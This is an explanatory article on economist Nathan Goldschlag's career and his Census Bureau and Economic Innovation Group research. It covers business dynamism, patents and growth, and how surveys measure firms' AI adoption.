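# Nathan Goldschlag: career and research at the US Census Bureau and the Economic Innovation Group

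## Education, posts and the data he helped to build

Nathan Goldschlag is an American economist who studies how firms start, grow and close, and how they adopt new technology. He worked at the US Census Bureau from 2008 to 2025, mostly at its Center for Economic Studies (CES), and then became Director of Research at the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a policy organisation in Washington, DC. People who argue about AI and the economy cite him mainly because he belonged to the Census team that asked businesses directly whether they used AI and whether it had changed their staffing. Statistical agencies tend to start measuring a technology only after it has spread, but in *AI and Jobs* (2025), an episode of EIG's podcast The New Bazaar, Goldschlag said that the Bureau had started early with AI and so has a record of how its use grew.

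According to his CV, updated in March 2026, Goldschlag received a BA in economics from the University of Central Florida in 2008 and joined the Census Bureau's Economic Directorate as a business analyst the same year. In 2014 he moved to the Bureau's Center for Economic Studies as an economist. He received his PhD in economics from George Mason University in 2015 while on the Bureau's staff. He became a senior economist at the Center in 2016 and a principal economist in 2022.

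The Economic Innovation Group's announcement of his hiring is undated, but he was in the job by 16 May 2025, when the podcast episode came out. The announcement credits him with leading research at CES on business dynamics, entrepreneurship and the economic effects of technology. It also lists the parts of his published work that EIG wanted: high-tech industries; patenting and fast-growing firms; regulation and the long decline in business dynamism; AI and robotics; and where inventors and scientists work. Some bibliographic profiles are out of date, including EconPapers' *Details about Nathan Goldschlag*, which still lists CES as his workplace.

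### Firms, establishments and confidential records

CES is a research unit within the Bureau whose economists use its records on businesses and workers for academic research, and also repair and extend those records. In *Revolutionizing Economic Measurement at the Census Bureau*, the Bureau's deputy director, Jarmin (2026), traces the centre's standing to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when visiting researchers such as John Haltiwanger and Mark Roberts used its data to change how economists understood businesses and labour markets.

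They wanted microdata, meaning records on individual businesses or people rather than published totals. Federal law requires the Bureau to keep these records confidential, and business records are especially hard to disguise. Local people could recognise a county's only car plant from its industry and headcount, even without its name. National agencies in most countries release no microdata on individual places of business for this reason, according to *Improving The Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database*, a 2014 CES working paper. The paper is about the Bureau's partial remedy, a public file of simulated businesses. Stinson, White and Lawrence explain in *Upcoming Improvements to the Longitudinal Business Database and the Business Dynamics Statistics* that researchers need an approved project to use the real records and must work in a secure Federal Statistical Research Data Center.

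Nearly everything Goldschlag has measured depends on the difference between a firm and an establishment. An establishment is a single place of business, such as a shop, factory or office. A firm is the enterprise that owns it, and an employer firm is one with at least one paid employee. A bakery company with twelve shops is one employer firm and twelve establishments. When it opens a thirteenth shop, the count of new establishments goes up by one and the count of new firms does not change. Most small businesses have only one location, so each counts as one firm and one establishment. Even so, a statistic on "new businesses" can mean quite different things depending on whether it counts firms or establishments.

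### Redesigning the Longitudinal Business Database

The Bureau keeps a list of US employers, the Business Register, which it updates from tax records and surveys. The Longitudinal Business Database (LBD) links each year's list to the next to show which firms opened, grew or closed. It covers private non-farm employers from 1976 onwards. Jarmin and Miranda (2002) described the first version in *The Longitudinal Business Database*. Since 2009 the Bureau has published the Business Dynamics Statistics, a set of tables drawn from the LBD that anyone can download.

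Goldschlag was one of eight economists who documented a rebuilt version of the Longitudinal Business Database (LBD). *Redesigning the Longitudinal Business Database* (Chow, Fort and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Bureau merged the LBD with a parallel system it had developed for the Small Business Administration, reprogrammed both, and released new public tables in September 2020 and new microdata that November.

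The hardest part is record linkage, deciding whether two records in different years describe the same business. A firm with 50 employees and one location might change the employer identification number under which it files payroll taxes, perhaps because of a legal reorganisation. Its staff, building and work stay the same, but in the raw records the old number disappears and a new one appears. An analyst who relied on these numbers would count one closure that destroyed 50 jobs and one start-up that created 50. In a town of twenty such firms, that one change would produce start-up and closure rates of 5% each in a year when no firm had opened or closed. The error would also last, because a thirty-year-old firm would be recorded as new and counted among the "young firms" (those aged five or less) for years.

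The redesigned system first matches records on the Bureau's own establishment identifiers, which settles the great majority of cases. It then handles firms that grew from one location to several, or shrank back to one, because before 2002 that change automatically altered the identifier. For these firms, it looks for the same tax number and then narrows the candidates by ZIP code, street address, name and county. Finally, it compares the names and addresses of the remaining single-location firms to match apparent closures with apparent openings. It makes 72 passes that allow progressively looser spelling, plus four that look for shared words in business names. To decide how loose the matching could be, reviewers went through 2,900 candidate matches by hand, with three people checking each one.

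These repairs matter more for earlier years. For 1980–81, about 7% of establishment records needed a link other than the main identifier, compared with around 1% by 2018. The program also searches up to seven years back for businesses that went dormant and returned, which account for roughly a tenth of apparent establishment openings.

The team also had to correct the timing of openings and closings. A small company that opens a second shop in 2014 may file one payroll return for both, and the Bureau may learn of the new shop only from the Economic Census, which it conducts for years ending in 2 and 7. Without a correction, recorded openings and closings cluster in those years. The team therefore fitted a statistical model to establishments with known dates and used it to assign a likely year to the rest. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this step is weak because the known dates come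 almost entirely from large companies and the missing ones from small companies. Assigning years this way smooths the national series, but they warn researchers not to trust the assigned date of any single establishment.

The register files on single-location firms for 1976 and 1981 were missing. In 2009 CES staff had saved the contents of more than 2,500 tapes before the Bureau scrapped an old mainframe, and the redesign team wrote code to convert the relevant files from obsolete formats. Partly as a result, the 1981 count rose by 232,000 establishments, or 5.3%.

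These changes affected some published numbers much more than others. Net job creation hardly moved, and the old and new series have a correlation above 0.98. One would expect that from the 50-person example, where the false closure and the false start-up cancel out. The share of firms that are new was about half a percentage point lower on average in the new series. The share aged five or less was 6.3 points lower in 1982 but only 0.6 points lower in 2014, so the old series had overstated the decline in young firms' share between those years. The wider slowdown still appears in the new series, where the rate at which establishments open fell by 5.4 points between 1978 and 2016, compared with 4.7 points in the old one.

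### Links to patents, trademarks and fast-growing firms

Once each business has a stable history, researchers can link other records to it. Goldschlag's CV lists new links from Census microdata to patents and trademarks among his work for the Bureau. The task resembles the matching inside the LBD, but there is less information to match on, because a patent names its owner without giving the owner's payroll tax number. In 2018, he and four colleagues published a technical note on improving the match between patent owners and firms, and he wrote another paper with John Cuffe on using the programming language Python to link business records. The links let economists study whether a firm hired more people after it registered a trademark, which requires both trademark and payroll data.

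He also helped to connect Census records to UMETRICS, a collection of university data on researchers and research spending. An early product was a 2015 article in *Science*, with Nikolas Zolas as lead author, on where new PhD recipients went to work and what they earned.

Two further projects produced statistics for general use, one set on high-tech industries and one on high-growth firms. Both depend on the data work described above. The high-tech series begins in the 1970s, and the official industry classification has changed several times since then, so the series needs a single industry code for each establishment throughout, which the redesigned LBD supplies. The statistics on high-growth firms need reliable links from year to year, because otherwise a company that changes its tax number while expanding drops out of the data.

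### The co-authors

Goldschlag's CV lists 31 articles, chapters, working papers and technical notes. He wrote all of them with others except a note on surname identifiers in census data. Zolas, a Census Bureau economist, co-wrote eleven of them, more than anyone else, on subjects from patents and trademarks to the use of advanced technology.

Lucia Foster and Emin Dinlersoz, also of the Census Bureau, are co-authors of the papers based on the Bureau's technology surveys. Dinlersoz, a principal economist at CES, leads its team on firms' use of technology and helped to develop the Business Formation Statistics, a separate Census series on new businesses. He also worked with Goldschlag on trademarks. Haltiwanger, of the University of Maryland, worked with Goldschlag on AI use and on start-ups. Javier Miranda, who built the original LBD with Ron Jarmin and later moved to research posts in Halle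 and Jena in Germany, wrote with Goldschlag on high-tech businesses and on robots in manufacturing.

Goldschlag worked with economists outside the Census Bureau on two frequently cited lines of research. He studied the careers of inventors with Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago. He and Alex Tabarrok of George Mason University examined whether regulation explains the fall in American entrepreneurship.

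### The 2010 census and the move to EIG

Record linkage can also be used to breach confidentiality, since anyone who matches an anonymous file to a list of names can identify the people in it. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), a group of fifteen that included Goldschlag, showed in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* that the published tables of the 2010 census exposed people to this risk. From 34 sets of tables they rebuilt individual records of sex, age, race and ethnicity. For 97 million people, they could prove from public data alone that the records matched the Bureau's confidential file, with ages grouped in bands. Goldschlag worked on the data, methods, software and first draft. Muralidhar (2022) had objected to the Bureau's earlier results in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, arguing that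 countless different reconstructions fit the same tables. That objection doesn't apply to the 97 million, who live in census blocks where only one reconstruction fits.

Goldschlag helped to finish that manuscript after he had left the Bureau, in a personal capacity and, as Abowd and colleagues note, without access to confidential data. At CES he could work directly with the microdata, but the Bureau reviewed papers for unauthorised disclosure before release, and its economists do not make policy recommendations on its behalf. He moved to EIG, which calls itself "an ideas laboratory and advocacy organization" in one press release and produces legislative proposals as well as research.

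In May 2025 Goldschlag appeared on The New Bazaar, hosted by his EIG colleague Cardiff Garcia. Garcia remarked that Goldschlag could now say what was on his mind, and Goldschlag replied, "The cuffs are off." He then spent much of the episode discussing other people's research and public data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and gave his opinion of how far each supported the more dramatic predictions about AI.

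## Business dynamism: start-ups, inventors and the slowdown in growth

Business dynamism is the rate at which firms start, grow, shrink and close, and at which workers move between them. Economists track it with gross flows, because net figures leave out most of the movement. If some employers in a town with 1,000 jobs add 150 jobs and others cut 150, the net change is zero, but the job creation and job destruction rates are both 15%. The start-up rate is the number of businesses that open in a year, divided by the average number in business that year and the year before.

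Dynamism differs from innovation, which is the arrival of new products and methods, and from productivity growth, which is a rise in output per worker or per unit of input. A new restaurant adds to dynamism but usually invents nothing, and an old factory can raise its productivity by installing a better machine while no firm opens or closes. But dynamism can raise productivity, because some businesses are much more productive than others in the same industry. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, noted that US manufacturers at the 90th percentile of productivity produce twice as much as those at the 10th. When workers move from less productive firms to more productive ones, total output rises without any new invention.

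The same paper measured the decline in US dynamism. The start-up rate for establishments fell from 13.7% in 1980 to 11.7% just before the Great Recession, and the exit rate fell from 12.1% to 10.3%. Job creation fell from an average of 18.9% of employment in the late 1980s to 15.8%, and job destruction from 16.1% to 13.4%. The share of firms less than five years old fell from nearly half to 39%. These figures predate the redesign of the LBD and probably overstate the decline.

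Some of the decline in dynamism may be harmless. Goldschlag and Tabarrok point out that one could also call dynamism "churn", and that it would fall if workers found suitable jobs sooner and stayed in them.

### Federal regulation

Both authors expected to find that federal regulation explained much of the decline. Federal rules had multiplied while the start-up rate fell, but those national trends were weak evidence that one caused the other, so the authors compared industries. If regulation was responsible, dynamism should have fallen most in the industries where regulation grew fastest.

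They took their measure of each industry's regulation from RegData, a database by Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin. It is based on the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains all federal rules in force. A program counts binding words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in each part of the code. A text classifier, trained partly on official descriptions of industries, then estimates the probability that the part concerns each industry. A part with 200 binding words and a 30% probability of concerning waste management would add 60 to that industry's score. On this index, waste management has more than ten times as much regulation as couriers, which is plausible.

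Goldschlag and Tabarrok matched the index to Census figures for 75 industries from 1999 to 2013. They used regressions to test whether dynamism fell in an industry when its regulation rose faster than elsewhere, controlling for lasting differences in dynamism between industries and for nationwide changes from year to year.

The estimated effect of regulation on start-ups is slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the effects on job creation and job destruction are also indistinguishable from zero. The results changed little after allowing two years for rules to take effect, separating general rules from industry-specific ones, or adding the rules that apply to an industry's suppliers and customers. Job reallocation (the movement of jobs between employers beyond what net growth requires) fell in about 73% of industries, including growing ones.

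The null result is imprecise because the standard errors are large. Judging by the published estimate, a doubling of an industry's regulation could accompany a change in its start-up rate anywhere from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of nearly 2. At the average pace in the data, regulation takes about two decades to double. The national start-up rate fell by only 2 points between 1980 and the Great Recession, so regulation could still have contributed a good part of the decline.

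Comparing industries also cannot reveal the effect of a rule that burdens all of them equally, because such a rule only shifts the national level for the year. The index leaves out state law, local land-use rules and court decisions, and because it counts binding words, it does not measure enforcement. The start-up measure counts establishments rather than firms, although the entry rates of the two move closely together. Andreas Madestam, who discussed the paper at its presentation, proposed a cleaner test that would compare finance with other industries before and after the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 sharply increased the rules on banks.

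Still, the decline appears in both heavily and lightly regulated industries, so its explanation should apply to both. Goldschlag and Tabarrok suggested slower growth of the labour force or slower progress at the technological frontier. They also suggested that large firms may now reorganise internally or change suppliers abroad, which US statistics on start-ups and closures do not record.

### First employees, inventors and AI researchers

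A small share of start-ups grow fast and account for a disproportionate share of new jobs, so it matters what makes a young firm grow. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag, Haltiwanger and Kim (2023) studied employees who join a firm in its first year but are not founders. They published the final version in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025.

Choi and colleagues used premature deaths to measure the effect of losing early staff, because these deaths should be unrelated to a firm's prospects. Comparing all firms that lost early staff with those that kept them would mislead, since people leave firms they expect to fail. In linked employer-employee records, start-ups that lost an early joiner had lower employment and revenue for at least ten years. Losing someone who joined later had only a small and temporary effect. An earlier version of the paper also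 compared early joiners with founders. A founder's death was more likely to close the firm, but the effects on firm size were similar.

Goldschlag and his co-authors conclude that early joiners carry much of a start-up's "organisation capital". NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* (2021) gives expertise and established customer relationships as examples. The deaths of early joiners are good evidence that losing the person harmed the firm, but weaker evidence of why, since a colleague's death can disrupt a small team in ways that a resignation would not.

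Goldschlag's CV lists two papers with Ufuk Akcigit on the employment of US inventors, the 2023 working paper *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* and a 2025 article in the *Journal of Economic Growth*. Patents don't include Social Security numbers, so the two economists matched inventors by finding people who might fit the name, identifying the employer separately, and keeping the person whom payroll records placed at that employer.

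In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), Akcigit, Chikis, Emin Dinlersoz and Goldschlag adapted the method to people who write academic papers. They followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, defined as people who had published more papers in AI and adjacent fields than in any other field. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

Pay is a large part of their explanation. The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. The top 1% in universities earned $301,000 and $392,000, so the gap between the two groups grew fivefold, to about $1.5 million. The figures probably understate pay in industry because they exclude unexercised stock options, and the data end before the boom in generative AI.

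To see how leaving for industry affects researchers' output, the team compared those who left with people of the same age and field who changed universities in the same period. Three years later, those who had left were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group and obtaining roughly six times as many patents. They earned 63% more. Patenting rose from a low base, and the share who patented at all increased by only 6 percentage points. The comparison only partly accounts for selection, because people who choose a company over another university may already have wanted to do more applied work.

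Few of the additional leavers joined young firms. After 2017, the share of researchers under 40 who moved each year to firms at least 20 years old with 1,000 or more employees rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share who moved to other firms stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues worry that knowledge will spread more slowly if frontier researchers gather in large companies and publish less, but they did not measure how far it spreads.

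### Are ideas getting harder to find?

How ideas turn into growth is the subject of Goldschlag's most ambitious paper on the economy as a whole. It answers an argument that begins with a model Paul Romer published in 1990. In the model, research adds to a stock of ideas that any number of firms can use at once, and output grows as fast as that stock does. This gives a simple equation:

growth = research efficiency × number of researchers

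Efficiency here means how much each researcher adds to the growth rate. If the number of researchers rises from 100 to 400 while growth stays at 2% a year, each researcher's contribution falls from 0.02 to 0.005 percentage points, a quarter of what it was. The American record looks similar. In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, a February 2026 essay from the Economic Innovation Group, Goldschlag and Adam Ozimek report that inventors' share of the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged.

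Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb concluded in 2020 that ideas were getting harder to find. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern of rising research effort and falling returns in many other industries and products.

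In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues objected that Bloom and his co-authors had inferred the growth of ideas from the growth of productivity, or from similar measures such as crop yields. This inference is valid only if a 1% rise in ideas always produces a 1% rise in output. If something else slowed output, the calculation would show a fall in research efficiency that had not happened.

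Teresa Fort, Goldschlag, Jack Liang, Peter Schott and Nikolas Zolas therefore measured the link from research spending to ideas separately from the link from ideas to a firm's growth. They used patents to measure ideas, and matched US patents to the LBD for 1977 to 2021. Since many patents are trivial, they also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

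They found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their 1977–81 level. The ratio fell among publicly listed companies, which helps explain why earlier studies had found a decline. Patenting had moved away from the firms those studies covered. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from above 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, and their share of breakthroughs fell from 73% to 12%.

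They also estimated how many more patents a given firm obtains when it spends more on research. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s with more than 4.5%. They then tested whether the average firm was patenting less after accounting for its research effort, and found a clear long-run decline in only two of 18 versions of the test. One of those two is the most obvious version, which compares patents granted with research spending, and its result gives some support to the view that ideas have become harder to find.

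The link from ideas to growth held up better. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. But the growth common to all the firms in the regression, after allowing for their patents, size and age, rose until the early 1990s and then declined steadily, ending close to its 1977–82 level. The peak is partly an artefact, because the Economic Census first covered finance in 1992.

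These regressions include only firms that patent. Such firms make up less than 1% of all firms but produced between 28% and 72% of total sales growth, depending on the period. According to the Economic Innovation Group essay, "all firms" experience the drag equally, but the regressions cannot establish that.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reached a similar conclusion from Census records on manufacturers. They found that the effect of research spending on productivity rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. Their result doesn't depend on patents, which matters because firms keep many inventions as trade secrets and patent others mainly to block competitors. Fort and colleagues accept that unpatented ideas might be the ones that drive growth, and that these could be getting scarcer. They are somewhat reassured by the steady link between patents and growth, which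 should have weakened if patents had become worthless.

The two sides also mean different things by research efficiency. Fort and colleagues count new ideas per dollar, while Romer's equation uses the percentage growth in the stock of ideas divided by the number of researchers. Suppose 10 researchers add 10 ideas to a stock of 100 in one year, and decades later 30 researchers add 45 ideas to a stock of 1,000 in a year. Each researcher now finds 1.5 ideas instead of 1. But the stock grew by 10% in the earlier year and 4.5% in the later one, so each researcher's contribution to growth has fallen from 1 percentage point to 0.15.

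Economists who think that ideas are getting harder to find put this into an equation with one extra term, β:

new ideas = efficiency × researchers × (stock of ideas)^(1−β)

Romer's model is the case where β is zero. When β is between 0 and 1, a larger stock of ideas still helps researchers find new ones, but less than proportionally. Ideas per researcher then rise, but growth fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. More patents per dollar are therefore evidence against a β above 1 but compatible with one between 0 and 1. Fort and colleagues reply that the growth rate of the total patent stock has risen, with large swings, which does not fit the expectation of a steady decline. But research spending roughly tripled, so the growth rate of ideas would also have had to triple for efficiency in Romer's sense to stay constant.

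### The bottleneck argument about AI

Goldschlag and Ozimek's essay applies these findings to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that powerful AI will amount to "a country of geniuses". Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI may supply millions of capable researchers and so a flood of new ideas.
2. If growth is slow because each researcher achieves less than before, as Bloom and his co-authors believe, then enough extra researchers will speed it up.
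3. Fort and colleagues found that firms still get as many ideas for their money, and as much growth from their ideas, as they used to.
4. Something else has therefore held growth back while research spending rose.
5. AI's ideas would meet the same obstacle, so a boom might not follow automatically.

The essay suggests several possible obstacles. Ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, as Akcigit and Sina Ates have argued. Slower growth in the labour supply has reduced the start-up rate. Large firms may use political connections to hold off competitors, even if federal regulation as a whole does not explain the decline in dynamism. These are only hypotheses in the growth paper, because its common trend is what the measured factors leave unexplained. Fort and colleagues add another possibility, that US firms now make and sell more through foreign operations, which their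 sales data exclude.

The argument is weakest in moving from the fourth premise to the fifth. The regressions add the contribution of patents to the common trend, so a drag lowers growth without limiting what new ideas can add. In 2012–17, patents predicted 2 points of the 6-point growth in patenting firms' sales. If AI tripled that contribution and nothing else changed, growth would be 10 points. A stable link between ideas and growth is, if anything, a reason to expect more growth from many more ideas. To be a bottleneck, the obstacle would have to reduce the benefit of each new idea, for example by keeping the idea inside the firm that found it. Fort and colleagues suggest that spillovers between firms may have declined, but they have not tested this.

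If slow diffusion is the problem, AI might also ease it. Fort and colleagues observe that a wide range of firms use Anthropic's Claude to raise their workers' productivity, and that such a technology may have a proportional effect on growth, though how quickly firms adopt it is a separate question. Goldschlag and Ozimek grant that AI could raise growth by making goods and services cheaper and by contributing ideas, and that it might help remove the drags they describe. But they argue that important bottlenecks would remain, and they want policy to encourage new firms and the movement of workers, capital and ideas between existing ones.

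## What it means for a business to use AI

It is hard to determine how quickly firms adopt AI, partly because businesses can use it in so many ways. An AI use rate is the share of businesses that answer yes to a survey question about using AI, so it changes with the wording of the question as well as with the technology. Goldschlag helped write the Census Bureau's questions as a member of the CES technology team, which identifies new technologies worth measuring and decides how to ask about them.

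The team has no survey of its own, so it adds questions to the Bureau's existing forms, according to *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025), a history of this work that Goldschlag co-wrote. Economists can compare a firm's answers about technology with its other answers, but the definition of AI differs from form to form. The team also has to guess which technologies will matter. CES had earlier proposed a question on self-checkout lanes for the 2017 Economic Census, when it seemed that every supermarket would soon have them. Some chains later removed theirs, and Amazon Go stores had no checkout at all.

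### The Annual Business Survey

The Annual Business Survey (ABS) goes to about 300,000 employer firms in most years and about 850,000 in Economic Census years. The 2018 form listed ten advanced technologies and asked how much the firm had used each in 2017. Economists later classed five of them as related to AI: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto and six co-authors, who did not include Goldschlag, found that fewer than 6% of firms, employing 18% of workers, had used any of the five.

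In 2019 the Bureau asked about AI by name. Firms could answer that they had not used it, had only tested it, or had used it a little, moderately or heavily. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Goldschlag and ten co-authors found that 3.2% of firms had used AI between 2016 and 2018, and that these firms employed 12.6% of workers. The 2018 list had included technologies such as voice recognition, which in its early forms often followed fixed rules that few people would now call AI, so the lower rate in the 2019 survey doesn't mean that firms were abandoning AI.

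The Bureau asked about AI again in 2023, for the years 2020 to 2022. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, writes that the use rate "remained at about 6 percent", but he is comparing it with the rate from the broader 2018 list. The rate had nearly doubled from the 3.2% in the 2019 survey, which also named AI.

The examples listed in a survey question can affect the answers even more than the definition of AI does. On a 2021 form for manufacturing plants, the Bureau asked about AI in specific jobs, such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and then about applications such as machine vision. According to Dinlersoz and colleagues, 23% of plants used some form of AI, or 13% under a stricter definition close to the one in the ABS. In the 2019 ABS, the rate for manufacturing firms was below 5%. The gap may partly reflect the difference between plants and firms and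 the two or three years between the surveys, but a respondent who sees "machine vision" on a form may also remember a camera on the production line that the word "AI" would not have brought to mind.

### Counting firms or counting workers

Suppose 100 firms employ 1,000 people, and the three firms that use AI employ 126 of them. The use rate is 3% if every firm counts equally and 12.6% if firms are weighted by employment. These rates are close to the 2019 results. They differ because the three AI users average 42 employees, compared with about nine at the other firms.

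The employment-weighted rate is the share of workers whose employers use AI, though people easily misread it as the share who use AI themselves. If one of the three firms has 80 employees and only its two designers use AI, all 80 still count.

The two rates can differ widely in the United States because a small share of firms has most of the employees. Allen (2026) reports in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and have 56% of employees. If all of them used AI and no smaller firm did, the use rate would be 0.9% by firm and 56% by employment.

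### A survey every two weeks

Soon after the technology team analysed the 2019 answers, developers released the first widely used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The ABS was too slow to track what followed. Its 2023 answers on AI came out in autumn 2024, when the newest answers were about two years old. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again, and a survey with a two-year lag can miss the start of the fast phase.

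The team therefore turned to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Bureau already ran to follow sales, prices and hiring. Its sample of 1.2 million employer businesses is split into six panels of about 200,000. The panels take turns, each with two weeks to answer, so each business is surveyed every 12 weeks. Results come out within about two weeks. To make this speed possible, the Bureau keeps the form short, with mostly tick-box questions. From September 2023, the form included two questions about AI: whether the business had used it in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", and whether it expected to do so in the next six months. For more detail, the Bureau occasionally adds a longer supplement on AI, and it still has the ABS.

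Only 10% to 15% of businesses reply. That yields about 20,000 answers every two weeks, enough for a national rate, but Goldschlag notes that the Bureau has to withhold about 28% of the state-level figures to protect confidentiality. A large number of answers also doesn't correct for any difference in AI use between businesses that reply and those that don't.

The share of businesses using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023, the first measurement, to 5.4% in February 2024 and about 10% in September 2025. Weighted by employment, the share rose from 4.5% to nearly 9% in the first five months.

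Comparing these rates with the ABS requires one more adjustment, because researchers working with the BTOS have included "don't know" replies in the total, while those working with the ABS have left them out. If 1,000 businesses reply, and 54 say yes, 846 say no and 100 don't know, the use rate is 5.4% by the BTOS method and 6.0% by the ABS method. Dinlersoz and colleagues calculate that the ABS method would also raise the actual BTOS rate to 6.0%, nearly double the 3.2% in the 2019 ABS.

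### Which firms adopt

Large firms use AI more than small ones. In the 2019 ABS, fewer than 3% of firms below the median size for their industry used it, compared with more than 5% of the largest 1%. Among firms of the same size, younger ones were more likely to use it.

The smallest firms in the BTOS now use AI slightly more than those a little larger, which is a new pattern. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 and found AI use rates of 23.3% for firms with one to four employees, 21.1% for those with five to nine and 40.7% for those with 250 or more. Earlier kinds of AI needed large stores of data, which favoured big companies. On The New Bazaar, Goldschlag suggested that a firm of two or three people that never had a marketing specialist can now get similar help from ChatGPT.

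Differences between industries are just as wide. In spring 2026 the rate of AI use was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. But size, industry and the other characteristics in the 2018 ABS, including details of the owners, explained less than a quarter of the variation in AI use between firms. In the winter of 2023–24, 81% of firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months said it did not apply to their business.

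Firms that use AI tend to be large. Acemoglu, Goldschlag and their co-authors examined why in 2023 by combining the ABS with the LBD's record of each firm's size. They concluded that firms that were already large were more likely to adopt AI and robots, and that adoption had not made them large. The finding covers only firms that had adopted AI by 2018, so it does not show whether chatbots and coding tools have since helped their users grow.

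Robots are easier to measure than AI because a factory can count them. From 2018 to 2021 the Bureau asked manufacturers how many robots they had, how many they had bought and what they had spent on them. Goldschlag used this survey in a 2023 working paper with Erik Brynjolfsson and four others on "robot hubs", places where robots are concentrated. The rate of robot use also depends on which businesses are counted. About 2% of all employer firms used robots in the 2019 ABS, while Goldschlag cites a rate of 12% among manufacturing establishments in 2021.

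### Hard cases and a change of wording

Some cases are clear under the original BTOS phrase, "in producing goods or services". A translation agency that drafts its translations with a language model uses AI in production, but a bakery that has a chatbot write its adverts does not, even if it uses the chatbot every day.

Other cases have no clear answer. An email program may use AI to filter spam and finish sentences without its users noticing. A consultant may paste a client's report into a chatbot to check it for typos. The client is paying for the report, so strictly speaking the consultant has used AI in production. But few managers would say their firm uses AI to produce its reports, and many would not know what the consultant had done.

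Goldschlag conceded on The New Bazaar that the question set "kind of a high bar" and would miss AI inside email or cloud software. He defended it by arguing that AI would raise total factor productivity (how much a firm produces from its labour and capital together) most when firms used it in production, and that auto-complete in email was unlikely to matter much. He may be right about auto-complete, but whether a firm uses AI in production is a poor test of how much AI raises its productivity. Saving 100 hours a month in a manufacturer's accounts department raises its productivity as much as saving 100 equally well-paid hours on the factory floor.

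In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", which covers the bakery's adverts. The use rate was 17.3%, compared with 10% in September under the old wording. The old rate had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September, so two more months of growth at that pace would have added less than a point, and nearly all of the jump came from the new wording. According to Allen, the change more than doubled the rate in manufacturing but raised it by only 47% in professional services. The rise was presumably smaller there because office work such as drafting a contract is also what a law firm sells, so the old wording already covered it.

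The change broke the series, so it no longer tracks growth continuously from 2023 to the present. It also revealed how much the old question had left out. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report on a longer set of AI questions that the Bureau asked that winter. Among firms using AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing and 45% in strategy and business development, while production was one of the least common functions.

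Even the new question misses some uses of AI. In the same responses, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but 23% had workers who used it in their tasks. The consultant who uses AI to check for typos puts the firm in the second group, but not necessarily in the first.

Soon after the change, Goldschlag wrote in EIG's newsletter that adoption was still "quite low" in many sectors. Even in the information sector, the heaviest user, more than six in ten firms had no AI in any function. He also looked at businesses' expectations for the next six months, since businesses had anticipated the faster growth of early 2025 when asked under the old wording. They now expected the national rate to rise by about 4 points, and by less than 10 points in every sector. He compared this with electricity, which took twenty years to go from 9% to 53% of the horsepower in American factories.

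His forecast was slightly too high. The rate had risen 3.3 points to 20.6% by mid-May 2026, according to the table of Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. TechInformed reported that a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper also found that businesses' predictions had become more accurate by late 2025.

By early October 2026 the rate had reached 24.6%. The Bureau then reworded the question again to comply with an executive order. As Willison documents, it now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The examples also changed from technical terms such as "machine learning" to tasks such as marketing, coding and customer service, which could remind more businesses that they use AI. So far the rate has shown no obvious jump or drop. The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and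 25.0%. The second covers the two weeks to 1 November 2026 and is the latest in Kent Applied's table.

### Are the Census figures too low?

Other surveys find much higher use. In November 2025, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work, according to the Real-Time Population Survey, in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming question workers directly. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero, Steven Davis of the Hoover Institution and colleagues (2026), reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Weighted by employment, the American rate was 78%, or 54% for large language models alone. The BTOS rate at the time was about 18%.

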